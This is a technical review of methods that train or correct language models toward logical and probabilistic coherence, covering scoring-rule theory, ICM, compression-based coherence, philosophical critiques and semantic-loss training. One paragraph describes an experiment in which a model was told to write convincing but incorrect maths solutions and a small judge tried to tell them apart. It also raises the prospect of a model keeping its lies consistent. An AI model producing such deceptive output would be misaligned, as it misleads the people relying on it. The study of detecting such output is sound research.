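The correction lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not A is true, so nobody has to know the answer to make it. On a graph of P(A) against P(not A), the consistent pairs lie on a straight line that includes the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving from (0.7, 0.5) to this line at a right angle reduces the squared distance to each truth by the square of the distance moved, which is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

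The statistician Bruno de Finetti began this line of work with the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to every proper scoring rule, meaning an error measure on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they really hold. They proved that for any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. The logarithmic score is also proper, and for a statement and its negation, the guaranteed improvement in that score equals the trader's guaranteed profit in Paleka and colleagues' market. Absolute error is not proper, and the correction above doesn't change it. It stays at 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if A is false.

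The gain can exceed the guaranteed minimum when the rule is an inequality. In an example from Predd and colleagues, E can be true only if F is true, but a forecaster gives E 95% and F 55%. The nearest coherent forecast gives both 75%. This lowers the Brier error by 0.08 if E and F are both true or both false, and by 0.48 if only F is true.

None of this justifies a contradiction penalty by itself. A model that gives 0% to A and 100% to "not A" incurs no penalty, but if A is true its error is 2, about six times that of the original contradictory forecast. Only consistent pairs with P(A) between about 0.588 and 0.608 have a lower error than the original forecast whether or not A is true. If training could adjust the two probabilities directly, it might well move them to the nearest consistent pair. But it adjusts weights that affect thousands of other answers too, and the easiest change to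 those weights may produce a different consistent pair.

Rewarding confidence doesn't solve this. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes coherence losses built from proper scoring rules, with an extra term that rewards decisive answers. This term discourages a model from answering 50% to everything, but it would also favour both (0, 1) and (1, 0) over (0.6, 0.4), even though only one of the first two can be right.

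The guarantee also covers only the total error. If A is true, the correction lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0.6, so a user who asked only about A would get a worse answer, although the gain on "not A" more than offsets this in the total. The guarantee also depends on the rule being correct. If a program wrongly treated "Sydney is Australia's largest city" and "Sydney is on the coast" as alternatives, it would cut two good forecasts from 90% to 50% and raise the total error from 0.02 to 0.5.

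### From forecasts to whole models

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, apply the same geometry to a whole language model. They pair each prompt with another that should get the same answer, such as a paraphrase, and call a model coherent if it gives both prompts the same distribution over answers. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\hat\pi$ the nearest coherent model and $\pi^*$ an ideal model. If the ideal model is itself coherent, then

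$$D(\pi^*, \hat\pi) \le D(\pi^*, \pi_0) - D(\hat\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $D$ is a Bregman divergence averaged over prompts. Bregman divergences are a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. In words, the model gets closer to the ideal by at least as much as the correction moved it.

A model that gets closer to the ideal doesn't always give more correct answers. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 20% chance under one wording of the question about Australia's capital and 60% under another, with the rest going to "Sydney". By squared distance, the nearest coherent model gives Canberra 40% under both. The total squared error on Canberra falls from 0.80 to 0.72, as the theorem requires. But if the model answers with whichever city has the higher probability, it goes from one correct answer to none.

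The ideal model might also be incoherent, because prompts that look equivalent sometimes deserve different answers. A doctor and a worried parent who ask the same question about a drug may need different replies. Mohri and colleagues show that the ideal only needs to be nearly coherent, but how nearly depends on how divergence is measured. For squared distance, the ideal's divergence from coherence must be less than a quarter of the divergence between the original and corrected models. For KL divergence, the allowed fraction depends on the smallest probability that any answer receives. If that probability is 0.001, the fraction is about one four-millionth, and language models give most possible outputs probabilities far below 0.001.

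Their proofs also require the set of permitted models to be convex, meaning that blending the outputs of any two permitted models gives another permitted model. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally meet this condition, so the theorem describes what an ideal correction would achieve, and ordinary training may not find that correction.

For a softer version of the method, a developer minimises

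$$D(\pi, \pi_0) + \lambda \cdot \text{disagreement}(\pi)$$

This is a contradiction penalty plus a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The second term does what the penalty cannot, since it makes a jump from (0.7, 0.5) to (0, 1) expensive. The guarantee still applies if the remaining disagreement is small enough compared with the original model's. (Mohri and colleagues equate this with a small $\lambda$, but a larger weight leaves less disagreement.)

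They also divide the correction into two steps. The first finds the nearest coherent outputs without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, and the second finds the permitted model nearest to those outputs. With KL divergence, the first step takes the geometric mean of each answer's probabilities under the two wordings, which is about 0.35 for Canberra and 0.57 for Sydney, and the second rescales these values to 38% and 62%. They prove that the two steps give the same result as the direct correction for KL divergence, squared distance and several other common measures.

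A developer who can't decide which divergence measure to use might choose the coherent model that minimises the largest divergence from the original across several measures. Mohri and colleagues show that this minimax approach can make the model worse. In their counterexample, a model should give the same answer to two prompts, but it answers "1" to the first and "2" to the second, both with certainty. One measure puts a heavy weight $M$ on the probability of "1" at the first prompt, and the other puts the same weight on the probability of "2" at the second. The minimax solution gives each answer a probability of 50% on both prompts.

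Now suppose the right answer to both is "2". Under the second measure, the original model's error is 1 and the compromise's is $(3+M)/8$, so the compromise is worse whenever $M$ exceeds 5. This is because the original was entirely right on the prompt that mattered most, and the compromise is not. With $M = 13$, the compromise has an error of 2, while correcting the model under the second measure alone would have left an error of 0.125. So the guarantee requires the developer to decide in advance which mistakes matter.

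### Labels that predict one another

A small correction is useful only if the model starts near the truth. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, attempt something more ambitious, which is to recover correct labels for a whole dataset from a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

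$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can guess each label $y_i$ for an example $x_i$ after seeing the rest. $I$ counts contradictions under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct. The search works like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
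2. Pick another example, giving strong preference to those that share a consistency rule with examples already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest $U$.
5. Accept the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\Delta$, accept it anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

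The last step stops the search from settling too early on a poor set of labels. At the start, the search accepts a change that lowers $U$ by 5 about 61% of the time, but after a hundred steps it accepts such a change only about 6% of the time. It can also return to an example and change its label, and on average it takes two to four steps per example.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and its reverse. The consistency rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them apply a single standard, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. Logic alone cannot distinguish these two, and the same ambiguity prevented CCS from determining which end of its direction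 meant "true". ICM chooses the labelling that favours honesty and correct code because the pretrained model has learned how people use words like "harmless" and so assigns it a higher probability.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. This table gives their accuracy on new examples, along with that of CCS probes:

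| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not given |

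The reference labels for Alpaca came from individual crowdworkers, and those for the other datasets were the correct answers. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so human labels would have limited the model's accuracy there.

The TruthfulQA result gives the most reason to hope that coherence leads to truth. The test consists of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, so a method that found only the most popular opinion should have done badly. However, the test dates from 2021, and Wen and colleagues cannot rule out that Llama saw it in training. They point out that the pretrained model scored only about 60% without ICM, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

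Labels with the same overall accuracy as ICM's but with random errors gave substantially worse results, so the advantage of ICM's labels doesn't come from accuracy alone. Starting the search with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

Removing the contradiction count lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On Alpaca, the search without it almost always ended by giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success and that the consistency rule mainly prevents this degenerate solution. The consistency loss in CCS had also added little.

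ICM finds only concepts that the pretrained model already connects with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. The example is deliberately extreme, but the same failure could be harder to notice if a company's definition of "harmless" differed from the most common one on the internet. The labels would be consistent with each other but based on the wrong definition. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check how the model interprets its instructions.

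In their largest experiment, they used ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant against it. They compared this assistant with one trained against a reward model that was trained on Anthropic's human labels. A third reward model scored the two assistants equally on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. When the first two reward models were tested directly, with 5,000 training examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average, largely because of two difficult test sets on which most of the other reward models were close to chance.

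### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \dots + \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using a code based on the model's predictions. A set of answers is therefore coherent when the model can compress it well. Answers that follow a common pattern take fewer bits than a collection of unrelated exceptions.

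In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. It gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The first combination takes 1.74 bits to encode and the second 2.51, so the first is more coherent, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise when burgers are considered alone. Considering the two questions together improves the guess, but the more coherent answer is still wrong if this particular person likes mustard and ketchup.

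Qiu and colleagues condition each answer only on earlier ones, whereas ICM conditions it on all the others. The difference matters when claims support each other circularly. Suppose two conspiracy claims are each certain if the other is true, and the model gives them a 0.1% chance of both being true and a 99.9% chance of both being false. ICM's mutual predictability score is perfect whether both claims are accepted or both are rejected, because the answer to one makes the answer to the other certain. Under Qiu and colleagues' compression measure, accepting both takes about 10 bits to encode and rejecting both takes almost none. Philosophers have raised the same worry about circularity in theories of how beliefs support one another.

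Qiu and colleagues then link coherence to accuracy. Suppose someone has correct labels for $N$ randomly chosen questions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between a set of answers' accuracy on the labelled questions and its accuracy on all of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labelled questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most 32 percentage points if the answers take 100 bits to describe, so a set of answers that is 90% accurate on the labelled questions is at least 58% accurate overall. If the answers take 1,000 bits, the limit exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. Coherence makes it safer to generalise from known answers, but the formula gives no guarantee without labelled questions.

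Their main theorem concerns which model should supply the probabilities. Of all the ways to favour short descriptions, the one that maximises a certain lower bound on accuracy uses the distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the one that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation. The result comes with several conditions:

- There must be labelled examples, and the method must weigh accuracy on them against description length.
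- $\delta$ must be so small that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is far larger than the expected description length. For answers that take 100 bits, that might mean $\delta = 2^{-1000}$, and the bound then says almost nothing until there are roughly 2,000 labelled examples.
- The theorem is about a lower bound on accuracy, not accuracy itself. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that another method could do better in practice, and they haven't run a comparison.

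The distribution a model learns in pretraining also differs from "the distribution that generates the correct answers", because people write down popular myths as well as facts.

ICM uses no labelled examples in its search, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its success. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the combined method when the pretrained model has in effect absorbed enough relevant labels and the number of new questions is comparable to the number of those labels. They give a heuristic argument but no proof. They warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large if the new questions have little to do with anything in the training data. People are also least likely to have their own answers to such questions.

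Qiu and colleagues' experiments are small. In one, GPT-5 solved difficult maths problems honestly or, when told to, wrote convincing but incorrect solutions. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read them separately. When it read related solutions together, the probabilities of the honest ones rose more, and this increase distinguished the two groups better than the separate probabilities did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from lies written on request and not from a model that had learned to keep its lies consistent.

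In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Much of the gain may therefore have disappeared by the end, although picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the peak. Someone without the correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop. When each round depended only on the previous round's answers, the model's answers sometimes narrowed to a small set of poor ones. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing half of each round's samples from the original model, which resembles the closeness term that Mohri and colleagues use.

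### What agreement is worth

Qiu and colleagues address the objection that maximising coherence would find any self-consistent story, including a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model makes most such stories improbable from the start, but they leave open whether the model rules out all but the right one. Philosophers have debated a similar question for decades about the coherence theory of justification, which holds that beliefs gain support by fitting together.

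Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, in *What Price Coherence?* (1994), argued against inferring truth from coherence. A detective believes that a suspect had a motive and that several witnesses saw him commit a murder, but also that another witness saw him two hundred miles away. These beliefs fit together badly. Then she comes to believe that the suspect has an identical twin, and everything fits. But the larger set cannot be more probable than the smaller one, since it contains all the same beliefs and can also be wrong about the twin. If the original beliefs have a 50% chance of all being true, and the twin's existence is 80% likely if they are all true, the new set has a 40% chance.

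Trenton Merricks replied in 1995 that what matters is whether each belief becomes more probable, not whether all of them are true together. By Klein and Warfield's standard, learning anything new would count against a person, because a longer list of claims is less likely to be entirely correct. Merricks's reply is reasonable when a detective has found evidence of a twin, but it doesn't help when a language model has invented the twin. A model penalised for contradictions can often remove them by adding an explanation instead of withdrawing a claim, and there may be no evidence for that explanation.

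A more general argument treats each claim as a report from a source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), assumed favourable conditions in which the sources are independent and partly reliable. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly $i$ of the $n$ claims are false, and let $r$ be how often a source asserts a false claim for each time it asserts a true one. Once every source has asserted its claim, the probability that all of them are true is

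$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 r + a_2 r^2 + \dots + a_n r^n}$$

Each false claim multiplies the chance of getting these reports by $r$, so reliable sources, with a low $r$, quickly make errors unlikely. Here are two invented sets of three claims, both with a 10% chance of being entirely true at the start:

| | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, $r = 0.5$ | All true after reports, $r = 0.1$ |
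|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 20% | 0% | 70% | 35% | 83% |
| Second set | 0% | 90% | 0% | 31% | 92% |

The first set is more likely to be true when the sources are weak, and the second when they are strong. A coherence score depends on how the claims relate to one another, not on how reliable the sources are, so either ranking of the two sets will be wrong for one kind of source. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no measure can rank all sets of claims by coherence so that, other things being equal, the more coherent set is always more likely to be true. Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005).

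Without those favourable conditions, agreement between sources may not make a claim any more likely to be true. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a source asserts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One report raises the probability to 31%, and three independent reports raise it to 88%. If two of the three sources copied the first, the probability stays at 31%. If the sources would have asserted the claim equally often whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 10%.

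A language model's answers all come from the same weights, so they resemble copied reports more than independent ones. Checking them against each other is like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. If a model has learned a misconception, training on its majority answer can make the error permanent.

Defenders of coherence can reasonably reply that the independent sources may be in the training data. Surveyors, diplomats and encyclopedia writers all had their own reasons to write that Canberra is Australia's capital, and a model trained on their writing has learned something like their combined testimony. This may be why ICM works on questions that many people have written about. The reply is weaker for myths, which spread by copying, and for subjects few people have written about.

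A developer can also make the checks more independent, for example by solving a problem with two unrelated methods or comparing a model's answer with a measurement. Laurence BonJour's defence of coherence theory in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) similarly relies on a steady supply of observations. New observations can contradict a set of beliefs, so a set that stays coherent as they arrive has passed tests that an invented story has not.

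Even Olsson grants coherence a negative role, since a conflict between beliefs is a reason to recheck them. This is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, because a contradiction proves that something is wrong and the smallest correction that removes it reduces the error. The philosophers' results compare sets that are already free of contradiction, where a higher coherence score does not prove that a set is more likely to be true.

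### Should every contradiction go?

The philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has carefully checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. The admission seems honest and reasonable, yet it contradicts the book's claims taken together.

Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the author should be 95% confident that there is at least one error. These 301 beliefs contradict each other only when all of them are taken together, so a program that compared claims in pairs or triples would find nothing. A solver that checked the whole set would find the contradiction and look for the smallest change that removed it. If it weighted beliefs by confidence, as Kassner and colleagues'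 method does, it would drop the belief with the lowest confidence, which is the admission of error, and the remaining beliefs would imply that the book has no errors.

The repair would also make the author less accurate. Of the original 301 beliefs, the author can expect about 297.95 to be true. After replacing the admission with the claim that the book has no errors, the expected number falls to 297.05. Any other repair lowers the expected number further, because it reverses at least one belief that is 99% likely to be true. So if a model must answer only "yes" or "no", a contradictory set of answers can have the highest expected accuracy.

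Some philosophers reply that a rational person must still avoid contradiction, so the author should consider each claim probable without fully believing it. Others, including David Christensen in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), argue that logic constrains degrees of confidence rather than yes/no beliefs. Both replies support scoring the probabilities. Being 99% confident in each claim and 95% confident that there is an error somewhere is coherent, so the theorem of Predd and colleagues gives no reason to change those probabilities.

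A simple test separates such cases from real incoherence. If a set of claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so the expected number of false claims is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. A model is therefore incoherent if its doubts about a contradictory set add up to less than 1. For the book, the doubts add up to about 3.05 (3 for the claims and about 0.05 for the admission), so there is nothing to penalise. If a model gives each of the three statements about the sparrow a probability of 2/3, its doubts add up to exactly 1, which is just enough. If it is 99% sure of each, they add up to only 0.03, and at least one of those probabilities has to come down.

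## Losses built from logical rules

A model that is 99% sure of each of the three sparrow statements should lower at least one of those probabilities. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, can make that change only if the rule is written as a smooth function of the probabilities. This method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A count of broken rules doesn't work as the loss, because it usually stays the same when the probabilities change slightly. For example, a model that answers "no" when it gives "yes" a 30% chance would still answer "no" at 31%.

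### Logic with degrees of truth

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, replaced true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. They used t-norms, functions that extend "and" to such numbers, along with matching functions for "or" and "if". Here are three common versions, with their values when A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.3:

| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
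|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $ab$ = 0.27 | $\min(a,b)$ = 0.3 | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ = 0.2 |
| A or B | $a+b-ab$ = 0.93 | $\max(a,b)$ = 0.9 | $\min(1,\,a+b)$ = 1 |
| A implies B | $\min(1,\,b/a)$ = 0.33 | $b$ if $b<a$, otherwise 1 = 0.3 | $\min(1,\,1-a+b)$ = 0.4 |

All three versions match ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but they don't work equally well for training. The Łukasiewicz "or" has already reached its maximum here, so training can't increase it, even though neither statement is certain. Li and colleagues chose the product version. If the rule is "the model gives every example its correct label", the negative logarithm of the product version is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on labelled data. Labels and logical rules therefore give loss terms of the same kind.

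They applied this to NLI models, which should obey some rules whatever the sentences are about. If P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_{\text{sym}} \sum \big|\log c(P,H) - \log c(H,P)\big| + \lambda_{\text{tran}}\, L_{\text{tran}}$$

where $c(P,H)$ is the probability the model gives to "P contradicts H", and $L_{\text{tran}}$ covers the rules about three sentences. If the model gives 80% in one order and 20% in the other, the symmetry term is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. It falls to zero if both become 80%, but also if both become 20%, and only the labels can favour one over the other.

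BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, often broke the symmetry rule. When a fully trained version found a contradiction between two sentences in one order, its verdict on the reverse order was inconsistent about 60% of the time. Across all pairs, including those where it found no contradiction, the rate was 18%. Li and colleagues report both figures because a model can lower the second by predicting fewer contradictions. Adding the losses greatly reduced both. They claim that accuracy did not suffer, but do not claim that it rose substantially. A model trained on 1% of the labels with the extra losses was much more consistent than one trained on all the labels without them. A model with so few labels would normally be the less accurate of the two, so its greater consistency is not good evidence of greater accuracy.

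With t-norms, the penalty depends on how the rule is written. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) gives this as a reason to avoid them. "A implies B", "either not A, or B" and "not B implies not A" are logically equivalent, but with the probabilities above, the product version gives them values of 0.33, 0.37 and 0.14, and so losses of 1.10, 0.99 and 1.95.

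### Semantic loss

The alternative that Calanzone and colleagues use is semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It lists every way the statements could be true or false, adds up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm:

$$L = -\log \sum_{z\ \text{satisfies the rule}}\ \ \prod_{j:\,z_j=\text{true}} p_j \prod_{j:\,z_j=\text{false}} (1-p_j)$$

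Here $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to statement $j$. Equivalent ways of writing a rule allow the same combinations, so they have the same loss.

Let A be "a daffodil is a flower" and B "a daffodil is mortal", with the rule that A implies B. If $P(A)=0.9$ and $P(B)=0.3$, and the two are independent, the combinations are:

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | yes |
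| true | false | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.37, so the loss is about 0.99. Raising $P(B)$, the probability of the conclusion, to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 0.09. Lowering $P(A)$ to 0.1 instead cuts it to about 0.07, so the model can get a slightly lower loss by giving a low probability to the statement that a daffodil is a flower.

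Denying the premise is sometimes the right repair. Suppose A is "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and B is "Australia's parliament sits in Sydney", with the same probabilities as before. The loss is identical, but now A is the statement to reject. The slope of the loss is about −2.4 for $P(B)$ and 1.9 for $P(A)$, so training initially pushes harder toward accepting B than toward rejecting A. This happens because the model assigns a higher probability to A (90%) than to "not B" (70%). The stronger push toward B favours the correct repair in the daffodil case, but in the Sydney case it leads the model from a confident misconception to another false belief.

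In an earlier paper, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, acknowledge that semantic loss can make a model less factual. Their remedy is to add a known fact to the rule. If A is known to be true, the only acceptable combination is the one where A and B are both true:

| | Loss from the rule alone | Loss from the rule plus "A is true" |
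|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| $P(B)$ raised to 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| $P(A)$ lowered to 0.1 | 0.07 | 3.51 |

Anchoring the loss to a known fact closes this escape route, but it also turns the training into ordinary supervised learning. When A is known to be true, the loss equals $-\log P(A) - \log P(B)$, which is cross-entropy on two statements labelled "true". The label for B comes from combining the fact with the rule. If A is known to be false, the loss becomes $-\log(1-P(A))$ and gives no training signal for B. Any gain in accuracy comes from the facts and the rules, which someone had to get right beforehand.

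Like the CCS loss, semantic loss penalises reasonable uncertainty. "The coin will land heads" (A) implies "the coin will not land tails" (B), and a sensible model gives each a probability of 50%. These probabilities are coherent, but the formula treats the statements as independent and gives the rule a probability of only 0.75, for a loss of 0.29. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain that A is false or certain that B is true. The product t-norm does better on this example because its loss is zero whenever $P(B)$ is at least as high as $P(A)$, which is what the probability axioms require. Calanzone and colleagues accept that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

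Listing every combination of true and false values is impractical for large rules, since 20 statements have more than a million combinations. Calanzone and colleagues therefore compile each rule into a circuit, a compact graph of sums and products that gives the same total without the full list. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds in their main experiments.

### LoCo-LM

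Calanzone and colleagues call their trained models LoCo-LMs, short for "logically consistent language models". They trained the models on BeliefBank's facts about seven subjects (albatross, computer, ant, adder, ape, cypress and daffodil) and tested them on facts about 85 others. The training set has 1,072 facts and the test set has 12,636. Applying 2,224 general rules to the seven training subjects gave about 14,000 specific rules.

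The first experiment used Macaw, a model with 770 million parameters. The baselines were Macaw without further training, Macaw trained on facts with ordinary cross-entropy, and ConCoRD, a solver-based repair method that does not change the model's weights. Factuality is measured by F1 score, which is high only when a model accepts most true statements and few false ones. Accuracy would be misleading because about 90% of the statements are false, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 90%. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that a model obeys.

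| Training | Facts used | Factuality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with ConCoRD | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy | premises | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | premises | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy | 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss | 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cross-entropy | 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss | 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
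| Cross-entropy | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

("Premises" means facts that can serve as the "if" part of a rule, though some are also conclusions of other rules.)

The model in the third row had learned to call almost everything false, yet it still obeyed 72% of the rules that applied, so a consistency score can mean very little. The fourth row is much different, but the two models weren't trained on the same information. Semantic loss used rules that specify what follows from the facts, while the cross-entropy training data left those conclusions out. A fairer baseline would apply the rules first and then train with cross-entropy on the results. When the cross-entropy data did include most of the conclusions, in the 75% condition, cross-entropy matched semantic loss on consistency and slightly beat it on factuality. In the 10% condition,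 semantic loss produced a more consistent but less factual model than cross-entropy did.

In the second experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on different rules and scored it on all of them. One version learned only that a statement and its negation need opposite answers. Another learned only implications anchored to known facts, and a third learned the two together. Reverse implication means that if B is false, A must be false too. The last three columns measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and all scores are averages over four ways of asking for the answer:

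| Model | Factuality | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B with chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 7B, cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 7B, negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 7B, anchored implications | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
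| 7B, both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The most factual model in the table contradicted itself on 99% of negated pairs. It presumably ignored the word "not" and gave "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" the same answer. Adding the negation rule removed most of these contradictions, but factuality fell from 0.98 to 0.75. Calanzone and colleagues consider the combined model the best because it has the highest average across all their measures, though someone who only wanted correct answers to affirmative questions would choose the most factual model.

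The table also shows that training on one rule can reduce consistency on another. Training on implications nearly eliminated negation consistency, and training on negation cut implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.14. The combined model did well on reverse implication without training on it directly, but that rule follows logically from the other two.

The negation model failed almost completely in two of the four answer formats, which its averages do not show. It was consistent on 92% of negated pairs when it had to answer "true" or "false" and on all of them with "yes" or "no", but on only 1% with "correct" or "incorrect" and none with "right" or "wrong". In the last two formats, its factuality was also zero and its reverse implication score was 1.00. A model that rejects every statement would produce this pattern. The combined model was much steadier, with negation consistency between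 76% and 91% across the four formats.

Training made the combined model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose 19%, from 52.3 to 62.2, although Calanzone and colleagues say that fluency wasn't harmed. The increase is small compared with that for cross-entropy, which reached 116.9.

### New subjects and new datasets

The training and test subjects were different, so the high scores required some transfer. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that this transfer depends on similarity. In their example, a model that learns that an albatross can fly because it is a bird should work out that a cockerel can fly. Cockerels can fly, though poorly, but the same inference would also lead the model to conclude wrongly that penguins can fly.

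To test transfer more directly, they trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six broad categories, such as "dog", "mammal" and "boat", and asked it about 432 narrower ones. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model with two worked examples in its prompt. Negation consistency rose from 0.26 to 0.42 and implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80, but reverse implication consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The true facts in this test were properties that the narrow category shares with its broad one, so the test would not penalise a model that wrongly extended every property of boats to submarines.

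They also ran the BeliefBank models on EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments in which several statements jointly support a conclusion. The model trained on anchored implications scored 0.98 at every argument length, while the untrained model fell from 0.87 on the shortest arguments to around 0.6 on longer ones. But every statement in the test is true, so the trained model's score could reflect either transfer or a habit of saying "yes". Asked for "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid replies. The negation model, which had learned nothing about implication, also never answered "no" in this format and scored 0.99. The combined model, which sometimes answered "no", scored about 0.68 at every length, worse than the untrained model on short arguments and slightly better on long ones.

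### Making equivalent questions agree

Another kind of loss trains a model to treat logically equivalent prompts the same way, without using any facts. *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* (Yadla) describes one such method, called Contrastive Consistency Tuning. A program applies five logical transformations to problems from two reasoning benchmarks, FOLIO and ProofWriter, to produce pairs that have the same meaning but differ in form. Training combines cross-entropy with a penalty on the distance between the model's internal representations of the two versions. A penalty that only pulled representations together would be lowest if every prompt had the same representation, so contrastive methods usually also push unrelated prompts apart.

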